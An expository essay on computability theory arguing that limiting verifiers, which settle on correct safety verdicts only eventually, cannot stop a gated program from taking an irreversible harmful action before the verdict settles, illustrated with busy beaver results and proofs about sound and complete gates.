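# Why convergence in the limit does not protect against irreversible harm before convergence

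## Verdicts that are guaranteed to be right only eventually

A verifier is a procedure that takes a program and a property and returns a verdict on whether the program has the property. An ordinary verifier runs for a finite time, prints a correct "yes" or "no", and stops. Researchers in computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what algorithms can do, have proved that for a great many properties no verifier of this kind can handle every program. A *limiting verifier* meets a weaker standard. It runs forever and gives a verdict at every stage, but it changes its verdict only finitely often, and the verdict it settles on is right. How much protection this gives depends on what happens before the last change, and the hard case is a program that acts in the world while the verifier is still checking it.

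A limiting verifier is a computable function $g$ of two numbers, where $x$ encodes a program and $t$ counts stages. The verdict at stage $t$ is $g(x,t)$, which is 1 if the program is judged to have the property and 0 if it is judged to lack it. For every $x$ there must be a stage $s$ such that $g(x,t)=g(x,s)$ for all $t\geq s$, and this final value must be correct. Each verdict takes a finite computation, but it may take many stages for the verdicts to settle on the correct value.

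The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm solves it for all programs, but a limiting verifier is easy to write. At stage $t$, the verifier runs the program for $t$ steps and answers 1 if it has stopped by then, 0 otherwise. For a program that stops after 5,000 steps, the verdict is 0 through stage 4,999 and 1 from stage 5,000 on. For a program that never stops, the verdict is always 0, which is right. Lu (2026) uses this example in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, a study of when a learning agent can safely do without its teacher. Lu notes that although the verdict on each program changes at most once, a current 0 does not guarantee that the verdict will stay 0.

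The verdict at the present stage is the *provisional verdict*. A *mind change* is a stage at which the verdict differs from the one before. The *settling time* of $x$ is the first stage from which the verdict on $x$ never changes again, and every program has one. A *modulus* is any function $m$ for which $m(x)$ is at least the settling time of $x$, and a *computable modulus* is an algorithm that returns such a stage for every program. The definition of a limiting verifier does not require a computable modulus. Having one would give an ordinary verifier, which could compute $m(x)$, output $g(x,m(x))$ and stop.

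### What Putnam and Gold wanted the notion for

Two papers in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* introduced this kind of computation. In one of them, *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) relaxed the idea of a decision procedure in two ways. The machine may "change its mind" any finite number of times, and nobody has to be able to tell whether it has finished. Putnam calls a property $P$ a *trial and error predicate* if there is a computable function $f$ such that $\lim_{y\to\infty} f(x,y)$ is 1 when $P(x)$ holds and 0 when it fails. He describes such properties as decidable by "empirical" means, since someone who always posits that the latest answer is correct will make finitely many mistakes and then be right. But even after the machine has reached the correct answer, he writes, "we are never sure that we have the correct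 answer".

Putnam was working on a problem in logic rather than on checking programs. The logician Andrzej Mostowski had looked without success for a consistent formula of elementary logic that has no model in which every relation is a combination of computably enumerable ones. Putnam proved that no such formula exists, at least for logic without an identity sign. He started from a model made of trial and error predicates and converted it into one of this simpler kind. To do this, he attached to each object a guess at a "modulus of convergence", a stage by which the relevant verdicts have settled. If the guess is too early, a later verdict will differ and show that it was wrong, but nothing ever confirms a correct guess.

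The other paper was E. Mark Gold's *Limiting Recursion*. His definition covers functions as well as yes-or-no questions. A function $F$ is *limiting recursive* if there is a computable $G$ such that $F(a)=G(a,n)$ for all sufficiently large $n$. Gold came to this through the problem of learning, in which a machine sees more and more values of an unknown function and keeps guessing a program for it. Any guess that fits the data so far may fail on the next value, so no procedure that stops can guarantee a correct generalisation, and the natural requirement is instead that the guesses converge. Nine years later Schubert, in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, recounted that Gold regarded identification in the limit as a model of inductive thought, and had noted that a "thinker" who bases goal-directed activity on the current guess would eventually be acting on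 correct information. Gold later applied the approach to grammars, and Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles say that he was motivated partly by the question of how children learn languages.

Gold's thinker acts on every guess without waiting, including the wrong ones, but it makes only finitely many wrong guesses. This seems fine for a child learning to speak, because a year of saying "goed" does no harm that later speech can't repair. When the goal-directed activity includes running industrial machinery, it is much less clear that a finite number of errors will be small or do little harm.

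### Four grades of property

How much a verifier can guarantee depends on the property. Let $H$ be a particular harmful action, and consider programs that perform actions one after another.

- A property is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. "Does not perform $H$ within its first million steps" is decidable: run the program for a million steps and look.
- A property is *confirmable* (the textbook term is computably enumerable) if some algorithm stops on exactly the programs that have it and runs forever on the rest. "Hands its activity log to the operator at some point" is confirmable, because one can run the program and wait for the log.
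- A property is *refutable* if its absence always comes to light after finitely many steps. "Never performs $H$" is refutable. A single occurrence of $H$ disproves it, and no finite stretch of good behaviour proves it.
- A property is *decidable in the limit* if it has a limiting verifier. "Hands over its log at some point and never performs $H$" belongs here, and is in general neither confirmable nor refutable. The verdict starts at 0, moves to 1 if the log arrives and $H$ has not occurred, and drops back to 0 for good if $H$ occurs later.

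Every property in the first three grades is also decidable in the limit. For "never performs $H$", the verifier starts with "safe" and switches to "unsafe" if $H$ turns up, so it makes at most one mind change. The log example needs at most two. Putnam showed that a property has a limiting verifier with at most some fixed number $k$ of mind changes on every program exactly when it is a finite combination, by "and", "or" and "not", of confirmable properties. Some properties that are decidable in the limit have no such $k$. Suppose each agent's code contains a number that limits how often it may flip a switch, and the property is that the switch ends up off. The verifier can report the switch's current position and will eventually be right, but the number of mind changes grows with the number in the code.

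A property can also fall outside the fourth grade. One example is "always answers the operator again", which means that after every point in its run the program will give at least one more answer. Suppose $g$ were a limiting verifier for this property. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own code, so one can write a program $d$ that computes $g(d,0)$, $g(d,1)$, $g(d,2)$ and so on. After each verdict, $d$ gives one answer if the verdict is "no" and none if it is "yes", then computes the next verdict. If the verdicts settle on "yes", $d$ eventually stops answering for good. If they settle on "no", $d$ keeps answering forever. The final verdict is wrong in both cases, so $g$ cannot exist.

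Two nested limits would be enough to decide this property. "Gives at least $n$ answers" is confirmable, hence decidable in the limit for each $n$. The settled verdict is "yes" for every $n$ if the program always answers again, and otherwise becomes "no" once $n$ is large enough. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, showed that repeating Gold's limit operation yields every level of the standard classification of undecidable problems above the first. But the repeated limits do not yield a single running verdict. Schubert interprets a double limit as an ever-growing community of thinkers, all but finitely many of whom end up right, and adds that there is no strategy, even in the limit, for telling which ones do.

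### The limit lemma

There is an exact description of what limiting verifiers can reach, known as the limit lemma. In words: a property is decidable in the limit exactly when an ordinary algorithm could decide it with the help of an oracle for the halting problem, i.e. an imaginary device that says correctly of any program whether it ever stops. In symbols, for a set $D$ of programs,

$$\chi_D(x)=\lim_{t\to\infty} g(x,t)\ \text{for some total computable } g \iff D\leq_T \emptyset' \iff D\in\Sigma_2\cap\Pi_2.$$

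$\chi_D(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is in $D$ and 0 if not, $\emptyset'$ is the set of halting programs, and $\leq_T$ means "computable with access to". A set is in $\Sigma_2$ if, for some decidable $R$, $x$ is in the set exactly when there is an $a$ such that $R(x,a,b)$ holds for all $b$. It is in $\Pi_2$ if, for some decidable $R$, $x$ is in the set exactly when for every $a$ there is a $b$ such that $R(x,a,b)$ holds. Putnam proved the equivalence with $\Sigma_2\cap\Pi_2$ as his first theorem and remarked on the oracle version at the end of the paper.

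To prove the oracle version, we first use the oracle to turn a limiting verifier for $D$ into an algorithm that decides $D$. The algorithm goes through the stages $s=0,1,2,\ldots$ in turn and asks the oracle whether a search for a later stage with a different verdict would ever stop. At the first "no", the verdict has settled, so the algorithm outputs it. Conversely, an algorithm that decides $D$ with the oracle gives a limiting verifier. At stage $t$, the verifier runs the algorithm for $t$ steps, but instead of asking the oracle whether a program ever stops, it checks whether the program stops within $t$ steps. If there is no output yet, the verifier answers 0. The true computation consults the oracle only finitely often, so from some stage on all the replacement answers are correct and the output no longer changes.

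The first half of the proof uses the oracle to determine when the verdict is final. A limiting verifier produces the same verdicts without the oracle.

### Why a limiting verifier is attractive

Verdicts that are right only eventually are appealing because ordinary verifiers do badly on questions about behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) restates Rice's theorem of 1953 for safety properties. It defines an alignment property as a set $P$ of partial computable functions, the functions that programs compute (partial, because a program may give no output on some inputs). The property is non-trivial if at least one such function is in $P$ and at least one is not. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes belongs to a given non-trivial $P$.

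The proof shows that a verifier for $P$ would solve the halting problem. We can assume that the function with no outputs is not in $P$, since otherwise the same argument applies to the complement of $P$. We pick a program $q$ whose function is in $P$. Given any program $e$, we build a new program that runs $e$ and, if $e$ stops, then behaves like $q$. The new program has the property exactly when $e$ stops, so checking it for the property would decide whether $e$ stops.

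Rice's theorem covers only properties of what a program computes. As Gumbau Mezquita says, a structural property such as "has at most 100 states" is decidable. The theorem doesn't cover the million-step example above either, because that property depends on running time. The theorem also concerns only a single algorithm that has to be right about every program, so it doesn't rule out a verifier that correctly certifies some programs and gives no verdict on the others. Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full input domain is therefore stronger than the theorem supports.

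The same difficulty can be stated in terms of a *gate*, a procedure that holds an action back and may release it after finitely many steps. A gate is *sound* if it releases only safe actions and *complete* if it eventually releases every safe action. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a gate that must always halt and either accept or reject each proposed update to an agent. Its main result is that no such gate can both avoid every bad update and accept every genuine improvement when proposals may be self-referential. This remains true if the gate makes random choices with bounded error, or if it is hidden from whatever generates the proposals. Exact checking is possible when evaluation is bounded and the number of proposals is finite, but it is then exact only relative to the bounded score.

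A limiting verifier handles every program but does not have to stop. If we treat the $n$th action of a program as its output on input $n$, then "never performs $H$" is a non-trivial property of the function the program computes, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm decides it. Yet the simple verifier described above eventually settles on the right verdict for every program, without a time-out or a restricted programming language.

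For the property "never performs $H$", a verdict of "unsafe" is final as soon as it appears, but a verdict of "safe" is provisional at every stage, even for a program that really is safe. This is a problem because someone would rely on the "safe" verdict when deciding to let the agent act.

### The argument

Acting on a wrong "safe" verdict would be tolerable if one could repair the result. An action is *irreversible* if no later choice can restore what it destroyed. Whether an action is irreversible depends on what counts as a loss and which choices remain open. Deleting a file, for example, is irreversible only for someone without a backup. The term is also stricter than "hard to undo". *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) ran coding agents that modify their own source code in isolated containers without network access. It warns that access to production systems could let unintended changes spread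 in ways that are "hard to audit or reverse". Some of these changes would be repairable with enough work, but the argument needs at least one that nobody can repair.

The claim is also limited to what the guarantee of convergence rules out, and doesn't cover how often things go wrong. In the statement below, a program is safe if it never performs a harmful action of a given kind.

1. The verifier examines a program that stays the same throughout (an agent that rewrites itself violates this, which creates a further problem). For every program, its verdict on "this program is safe" changes finitely often and ends on the truth. It guarantees nothing else.
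2. Safety is not confirmable: no algorithm stops on exactly the safe programs. Hence no algorithm can signal, for every safe program and for no unsafe one, that the verdict "safe" is final.
3. An algorithm decides when to let a program act, using the verdicts so far and anything else it can compute, and it lets every safe program act after some finite wait. In other words, it is a complete gate.
4. From 2 and 3 it follows that the gate releases some unsafe program, since otherwise it would stop on exactly the safe ones. At least one unsafe program released in this way performs the harmful action before the verdict turns to "unsafe" and someone stops it.
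5. That action is irreversible.

For at least one program, the verifier fully meets its guarantee and the irreversible harm still happens, so convergence to the right verdict does not by itself prevent the harm.

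## Why no algorithm can announce that the verdict is final

If an algorithm could tell when a limiting verifier had reached its final verdict, a gate could wait for that moment. No such algorithm exists for an undecidable property, because combining it with the limiting verifier would decide the property. The short proof still works when we ask for considerably less than a signal of finality.

### From a modulus to a decision procedure

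Let $D$ be an undecidable property with a limiting verifier $g$, and suppose that $g$ has a computable modulus $m$. Given any program $x$, we could compute $m(x)$, output $g(x,m(x))$ and stop. Both computations take finitely many steps, and the verdict on $x$ never changes from stage $m(x)$ on, so the output is the final verdict, which is correct. This procedure would decide $D$, a contradiction. The proof works no matter how far $m(x)$ exceeds the settling time, so no algorithm can compute even a very loose upper bound on the settling times.

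A weaker requirement is to find a stage at which the verdict happens to be right, even if it changes later. Suppose the verdicts on some program run 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and stay at 1. Someone who stopped at stage 0 would have the right answer, although the verdict had not yet settled. In Proposition E.3, Lu shows that a procedure that always finds such a stage would let us decide $D$, just as a modulus would, because we could run the procedure and read the verdict at the stage it returns. So if $D$ is undecidable, every stopping procedure that stops on all programs picks a wrong verdict for infinitely many of them, since we could correct finitely many errors with a table. Lu proves this even for agents that can consult an outside source of answers, such as a database or a teacher, as long as $D$ remains undecidable with that source's help.

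A verifier's settling time can be uncomputable even when the property it checks is trivial. Suppose a verifier outputs 1 at stage $t$ if program $e$ halts at exactly step $t$, and 0 at every other stage. Its final verdict is 0 for every program, so it is a limiting verifier for a property that no program has, which is trivially decidable. But a computable modulus $m$ for this verifier would solve the halting problem, because if $e$ hasn't halted within $m(e)$ steps, it never will. So knowing the right answer doesn't tell us when a given verifier will stop changing its output. Lu's version of the result is more useful here because a gate needs only the right answer.

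Lu's Proposition E.4 shows that no algorithm can take the code of any limiting verifier and a program $x$, and always return a stage after which the verdict on $x$ never changes. If such an algorithm existed, we could run it on the halting verifier to get a stage $m(e)$ for every program $e$, and we could solve the halting problem by reading the verdict at that stage. The halting verifier changes its verdict at most once on each program, so the algorithm is impossible even for verifiers with that restriction.

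The impossibility result depends on requiring the tool to always return a stage. A weaker tool for the halting verifier could return a stage once the program halts and otherwise keep running. It would never be wrong, but it would give no answer for programs that run forever, for which the provisional verdict is right from the start.

Adding a second verifier to watch the first doesn't help. The second verifier could check whether the verdict has stayed the same from some stage $b$ up to the present. If it has, Goldfarb (2025) calls $b$ a "seeming" modulus in *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models*. But like Putnam's guesses at a modulus, the claim that the verdict has settled by stage $b$ can be refuted but not confirmed, so the second verifier's judgment that the verdict is final is provisional in the same way as the verdict itself.

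### Settling times of small machines

For very small programs, researchers have worked out how long one has to wait. The programs are Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A machine with $k$ states works on an endless tape of 0s and 1s, which starts as all 0s. For each combination of current state and symbol read, a rule either tells the machine to halt or fixes which symbol it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. There are $(4k+1)^{2k}$ such machines. In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó defined $S(k)$, one of the *busy beaver* functions, as the largest number of steps taken by any of these machines that halts.

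If a $k$-state machine is still running after $S(k)$ steps, it will run forever. So $S(k)$ is the first stage from which the halting verifier's verdicts on all $k$-state machines are final.

| States $k$ | Number of machines | $S(k)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | about $6\times10^{16}$ | unknown |

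If any of the nearly seven billion four-state machines is still running after step 107, it will never halt, so the verdict 0 ("has not halted") is final. Step 107 is much too early for five-state machines, one of which halts at step 47,176,870. The verdict on that machine is 0 until then and changes to 1 when it halts.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports the work of an online collaboration that proved the fifth value and rechecked the second, third and fourth with Coq, a program that verifies proofs. The history of the fifth value shows the difference between having the correct waiting time and knowing that it is correct. A competition in Dortmund in 1983 produced a five-state machine that halts after 134,467 steps. Anyone who took this as the longest possible wait would have wrongly concluded that the machine Heiner Marxen and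 Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989 never halts, when in fact it halts after 47,176,870 steps. This new record was the true value of $S(5)$, but nobody could prove it for 35 years, and in 1990 the busy beaver researcher Allen Brady predicted that nobody ever would. The Coq proof came in 2024, and contributors completed a second one in another proof assistant, Lean, in July 2026, according to that month's issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a newsletter on busy beaver research.

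The machines that halt caused little trouble, since a modern computer can easily run 47 million steps. The hard part was proving that the others never halt. Blanchard and colleagues reduced the 16.7 trillion machines to 181,385,789 by leaving out redundant ones. They ran these through a series of programs that each recognise some kinds of halting or non-halting behaviour, and had to write individual proofs for the 13 machines that remained. One of the 13, known as Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than $5.41\times10^{51}$ steps before entering a repeating loop, so no one could have found the loop by running the machine step by step.

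For six states, the numbers get out of hand. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the lower bound

$$S(6) > 10\uparrow\uparrow10\uparrow\uparrow10\uparrow\uparrow8.10,$$

which comes from a machine that a pseudonymous contributor called mxdys found in June 2025. Here $10\uparrow\uparrow n$ is a tower of $n$ tens, each the exponent of the one before, and the fractional 8.10 belongs to an extension of the notation. As Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) explains, $10\uparrow\uparrow3$ is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and $10\uparrow\uparrow4$ has far more digits than the universe has atoms. In the bound for $S(6)$, a tower slightly more than eight tens high gives the height of a second tower, and the value of that second tower gives the height of a third. Blanchard and colleagues and Quanta Magazine state a weaker bound, $2\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow5$,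 for the same record. It equals $2\uparrow\uparrow(2\uparrow\uparrow65{,}536)$.

The verdict on a six-state machine may remain "has not halted" for longer than anyone could wait, and then change when the machine halts. As of 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's main list of undecided six-state machines had 1,303 entries, or 608 if we count equivalent machines once. Contributors had run all the undecided machines for at least $10^{13}$ steps.

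One of these machines is called Antihydra. bbchallenge, the collaboration's website, describes it in ordinary arithmetic. A sequence starts at 8, and each new term is the previous term plus half of it, rounded down, so the first nine terms are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and 202. The machine halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Of these nine terms, seven are even and two are odd. If later terms were odd or even as randomly as coin tosses, the odd ones would almost certainly never get that far ahead. Researchers expect Antihydra to run forever, but they have no proof, and the question is closely related to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a similar sequence.

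BusyBeaverWiki lists other machines as "probviously halting", a blend of "probably" and "obviously". One of them is Lucy's Moonlight. As with Antihydra, the verdict has been "has not halted" at every stage anyone has computed, but the same kind of probabilistic argument suggests that Lucy's Moonlight will halt one day. Nobody could tell the two machines apart from their past verdicts. Researchers expect opposite outcomes because they have analysed what the machines do.

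### Why every computable waiting rule fails

A formula for how long to wait can work for small machines and fail for larger ones. The rule "accept 'has not halted' once a $k$-state machine has run for $10^k$ steps" is right for every machine with up to four states, and by a wide margin, since for four states it allows 10,000 steps when 107 would be enough. For five states it allows 100,000 steps, but the longest-running machine that halts takes more than 47 million.

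A faster-growing formula only postpones the failure. Aaronson (2020), in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, gives a short proof that $S$ eventually exceeds every computable function $f$. Since $f$ is computable, some machine with a fixed number of states $c$ reads a number $n$ from its tape, computes $f(n)$, and then counts down from $f(n)$ to zero before it halts. We can put in front of it a few states that write $n$ on the blank tape. Because $n$ has only about $\log_2 n$ binary digits, this takes at most $a\log_2 n$ further states, for some constant $a$. The combined machine starts from a blank tape, halts, and takes more than $f(n)$ steps. For all sufficiently large $n$ it has at most $n$ states, and $S$ increases with the number of states, so

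$$S(n)\;\geq\;S(c+a\log_2 n)\;>\;f(n),$$

where we round $a\log_2 n$ up to a whole number.

The collapse proof showed only that a computable waiting rule must fail somewhere. Aaronson's result shows that, for every sufficiently large $k$, some $k$-state machine halts after the rule has classified it as never halting. This result covers only the worst machine of each size, so it doesn't establish how common such machines are.

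### Counting the mind changes

A long wait doesn't establish finality, but a limit on the number of mind changes may look more promising. Putnam calls a property a *$k$-trial predicate* if it has a limiting verifier that makes at most $k$ mind changes on every program. Halting is a 1-trial predicate, and "hands over its log at some point and never performs $H$" is a 2-trial predicate.

An algorithm given $k$ can determine by counting that the verdict is final once it has changed $k$ times. But $k$ is only an upper limit, and the verdict on many programs changes fewer times. For example, a program that hands over its log and then behaves well forever causes only one of the two changes allowed. After that change, the count is the same whether or not a second change is coming, so the algorithm can't use it to determine whether the verdict is final.

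Putnam's proof that $k$-trial predicates are finite combinations of confirmable ones shows where the uncertainty lies. For each $i$, we can confirm "the verdict changes at least $i$ times, and the $i$th change is to 'yes'" by computing verdicts and waiting. Goldfarb writes out the combination for $k=2$. The property holds if there are two changes and the later one is to "yes", if there is exactly one change and it is to "yes", or if there is no change and the first verdict is "yes". We can confirm two changes, but "exactly one" and "none" also require that no further change will come, which no finite number of stages establishes.

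If an algorithm could compute the exact number of mind changes for every program, one could decide the property by waiting until that many had occurred and reading off the verdict. So no algorithm can compute this number for an undecidable $k$-trial predicate, even though it is always one of 0, 1, …, $k$. For the halting verifier, the number is either 0 or 1, and determining its value is the halting problem.

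Without a cap on the number of verdict changes, the last one can come much later. BusyBeaverWiki's *Beeping Busy Beaver* describes a function that Aaronson proposed to study a similar problem. It concerns machines that "beep" each time they enter a special state, and it gives the latest step at which a $k$-state machine that beeps only finitely often beeps for the last time. Four-state machines that halt do so by step 107, but the last beep of a four-state machine can come as late as step 32,779,478. A contributor proved this value in August 2026, according to that month's issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). The beeping function is uncomputable even with an oracle for the halting problem. A limiting verifier is easier to analyze in one respect, because its verdicts are guaranteed to settle on every program, and by the limit lemma a halting oracle could then find the settling time.

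### The objection that a single settling time is just a number

All these results are about algorithms that handle many programs, and a reader might object that in practice we have one program to worry about. Its settling time is a particular number, say 5,000, and the algorithm "print 5,000" outputs it. The settling time of any single program is therefore computable, and so is its final verdict, which is either 0 or 1.

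For every program, there is an algorithm that outputs its settling time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because if the property is undecidable, no single algorithm outputs the settling time of every program. Lu makes the same point about the answers themselves. For each input, some constant program returns the right answer, but choosing the right constant program for every input may require all the information in an undecidable set. As an example, Lu takes an undecidable set $H$ of numbers and defines a set $E_j$ for each number $j$, which contains every number if $j$ is in $H$ and is empty otherwise. A constant program can decide each $E_j$, because the answer is always "yes" or always "no". But a single algorithm that answered questions about all the $E_j$ would decide $H$, which no algorithm can do.

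For Antihydra, one of the two programs "print 'halts'" and "print 'never halts'" is correct. Both are easy to write, but nobody can currently prove which is correct. Someone deciding whether to let a program act needs to know which of the two is correct, so knowing only that a correct one exists doesn't help.

A more serious version of the objection is that every program anyone will ever run has a limited length, so these programs form a finite class. Any finite class has a lookup table of settling times, and a lookup table is an algorithm. Strictly speaking, the theorem does not rule out a computable modulus for the programs that matter in practice. The first five values of $S$ are such a table for machines with up to five states, and all five have been found.

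Still, a finite class may not be manageable. Extending the table to six states would require one more number, $S(6)$. Brubaker points out in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* that nobody can be sure of having found the longest run while the status of even one machine is unknown. Knowing which six-state machine runs longest before halting would be enough to decide whether any other six-state machine halts. One could run the two side by side, and if the other machine was still going when the longest-running one halted, it would never halt. Aaronson calls such a machine an "advice string" that solves the halting problem for all machines with $k$ states or fewer, but adds that using it would still take $S(k)$ steps.

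For larger machines, ordinary mathematical proof can't establish some entries of the table. Researchers have built a 748-state machine that lists all proofs in ZF, a standard system of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, and "has not halted" is final from the first stage. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZF can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the machine runs forever. It can't prove the value of $S(748)$ either, since a finite computation could use that value to determine whether the machine halts. Blanchard and colleagues mention improved constructions with 636 states and, pending verification, 432. Stronger axioms might settle such a case, but someone would first need a reason to trust them.

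### What remains possible for one particular system

The theorem doesn't rule out a proof that the verdict on one particular program is final. For example, each of the five-state machines has now been proven either to halt or to run forever, although no algorithm decides halting in general.

Most of the non-halting proofs by Blanchard and colleagues use one idea, which a small controller can illustrate. The controller has ten positions, 0 to 9, starts at 0, and moves two positions forward at each step, returning from 8 to 0. It performs the harmful action $H$ if it ever reaches position 7. A limiting verifier that only watches the controller run would output "safe" at every stage, but the verdict would always be provisional. Five checks can make it final by showing that each of the positions 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 leads to another of the five, since the controller starts in this set and 7 is not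 in it. For Turing machines, the same method requires a set of configurations that contains the starting one and no halting one, and every step from a configuration in the set must stay in the set. The set may be much larger than the set of configurations the machine visits, as long as it is simple enough to check.

Having a system's complete code, and even understanding it well, may not be enough to establish that a verdict about it is final. For example, a 25-state Turing machine goes through the even numbers greater than 2 and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. We know its code and can explain in a sentence what it does, and researchers have formally verified the construction. But it halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and that question has been open since 1742. Settling the verdict takes a proof about all future steps, like the one for the controller. Such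 a proof also depends on an accurate description of the system. If someone can push the controller to an odd position by hand, the five checks no longer establish that it is safe.

The chance of finding such a proof depends heavily on where the program came from. Aaronson remarks that human programmers explore only tiny corners of the space of possible programs, and that good programming practice often makes those corners smaller. A programmer who wants a proof can write the program so that a suitable set of configurations is easy to find. Skelet #1, however, was found by enumerating all five-state machines, and it needed a proof of its own even though its complete list of rules fits on one line.

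## How an unrecognised settling time lets a catastrophic action through

For most programs, nobody has a proof like the one for the controller, but someone must still decide whether the program may act. We can model this decision with a gate in front of one irreversible action. Suppose a space agency wants to launch a probe that runs a program $x$ and accepts no commands after launch. The harmful action $H$ might be steering the probe into a crewed station.

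A limiting verifier examines $x$ and gives verdicts $v_0, v_1, v_2, \ldots$, where 1 means "safe" and 0 means "unsafe". After each verdict, the gate either holds the launch or releases it. A hold lasts only until the next verdict, but a release is final. The gate needs no separate option to refuse, because holding the launch forever has the same effect.

The verifier's guarantee concerns the limit of the verdicts, which doesn't depend on any finite number of them. If we replaced the first million verdicts with coin tosses, the sequence would still converge to the right answer. But a release at stage $t$ can depend only on $v_0$ to $v_t$, which the guarantee doesn't constrain. The guarantee allows finitely many errors, so the verdict at stage 10 can be wrong as long as later verdicts correct it. If the gate released the launch at stage 10, those later verdicts can't reverse it.

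### A gate that reads only the verdicts

Suppose first that the gate receives the verdicts and nothing else, and that its designer knows only that they converge to the truth. Let the gate follow any rule at all, and suppose there is some sequence on which it releases the launch, at stage $t$. Now consider the sequence that starts in the same way and continues with "unsafe" forever:

$$\underbrace{v_0,\;v_1,\;\ldots,\;v_t}_{\text{the gate releases at stage }t},\;0,\;0,\;0,\;\ldots$$

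This sequence converges, so a limiting verifier could produce it for an unsafe program. The gate receives the same $t+1$ verdicts as before, so it releases at the same stage, this time wrongly. Every gate that ever releases anything therefore makes this error on some possible sequence. This includes a gate that waits for a million "safe" verdicts in a row, although there may be other reasons to trust it.

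The proof also applies to gates that aren't computable. Even a gate with an oracle for the halting problem would fail, because two programs with opposite final verdicts can produce the same verdicts up to stage $t$.

Making the gate's choices random doesn't help either. Let $p$ be the probability that the gate eventually releases the launch if every verdict is "safe". The probability that it has done so by stage $t$ approaches $p$ as $t$ grows, so if $p$ is 90%, this probability reaches at least 89.9% by some stage. If the verdicts are "safe" up to that stage and "unsafe" forever after, the gate launches an unsafe probe with at least that probability. In the worst case, then, the gate is almost as likely to release an unsafe program as one that is always judged safe.

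Knowing that there will be few mind changes may not be enough, because the proof requires only one more. The simple verifier for "never performs $H$" can change its verdict only once, from "safe" to "unsafe", but by then the gate may already have released on the "safe" verdict. If the designer knew that the only possible change was from "unsafe" to "safe", the gate could release at the first "safe" verdict and never be wrong.

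This proof has a gap, though. It shows that the gate errs on a possible sequence of verdicts, but the verifier in use might never produce that sequence for any real program. A gate that could read the program might be able to determine whether the verifier would produce that sequence for it.

### A gate that also inspects the program

Now suppose the gate has the full code of $x$. It can compute the verdicts itself, search for proofs and run simulations without a time limit, but it has to be an algorithm. Let $S$ be the set of safe programs and $R$ the set of programs that the gate eventually releases.

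$R$ is confirmable, since we can run the gate on $x$ and wait for a release. If the gate is sound, every program in $R$ is in $S$. If it is complete, every program in $S$ is in $R$. A gate that is both has $R=S$, so $S$ is confirmable too. Conversely, if some algorithm stops on exactly the safe programs, a gate can run that algorithm and release the launch when it stops. Therefore

$$\text{a sound and complete computable gate exists} \iff \text{safety is confirmable}.$$

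No algorithm can confirm, for every program that never performs $H$, that it never does. The construction from the proof of Rice's theorem turns any program $e$ into one that runs $e$ and performs $H$ if $e$ halts, so an algorithm that confirmed safety would also confirm that $e$ never halts. As *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) points out, such an algorithm could run alongside an ordinary simulation of $e$. One of the two would always halt, so together they would decide the halting problem. The paper, which is about gatekeeping for AI agents, derives all its impossibility results from plans of the form "first solve this puzzle, then …".

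A program of this kind can act while it works on the puzzle. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which argues that autonomous AI systems need human judgment, uses a system that acts at every step. It stays in one mode while a background simulation runs, and switches permanently to a second mode if the simulation halts. A probe built this way could send back useful measurements for decades before performing $H$, or it could send them forever. *The Ineliminable Anchor* also considers a group of verifiers outside the system. If the verifiers and the procedure that coordinates them are all computable, a single Turing machine can simulate the group, so the impossibility applies to the group as well. Any helper that made complete certification possible would have to supply non-computable information, and showing that a human can do this would take a separate argument.

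For any sound gate, we can write a safe program that it never releases. Let $d$ be a program that runs the gate on $d$'s own code and performs $H$ if the gate releases $d$. If the gate released $d$, $d$ would be unsafe, which contradicts soundness. So the gate holds $d$ forever, and $d$ never performs $H$. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) gives the same kind of argument for an AI system that checks programs and may answer "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". If the system is accurate, there is a well-behaved program for which it can never answer "well-behaved". The paper proves this for halting, then extends it to other properties, including some that matter for safety.

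Anyone who knows that the gate is sound can conclude from this reasoning that $d$ is safe. The agency could therefore add $d$ to a list of approved programs, but the amended gate would refuse another safe program of the same kind. No finite list is long enough, because if a sound gate refused only finitely many safe programs, we could list them all and get a gate that is both sound and complete, which is impossible.

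The first proof covers gates that have unlimited computing power but may use only the verdicts. The second covers gates that may use everything about the program but must be computable. Neither covers a gate with both the code and a halting oracle, because such a gate could use the oracle to determine whether $x$ ever performs $H$. The second proof also differs from Lu's result, which concerns procedures that must stop on every program, because it allows a gate to hold an unsafe program forever.

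### What the proofs leave possible

The proofs show that a sound gate can't also be complete. They don't rule out protection, since a gate that holds back everything is sound. They leave open how much a sound gate has to hold back.

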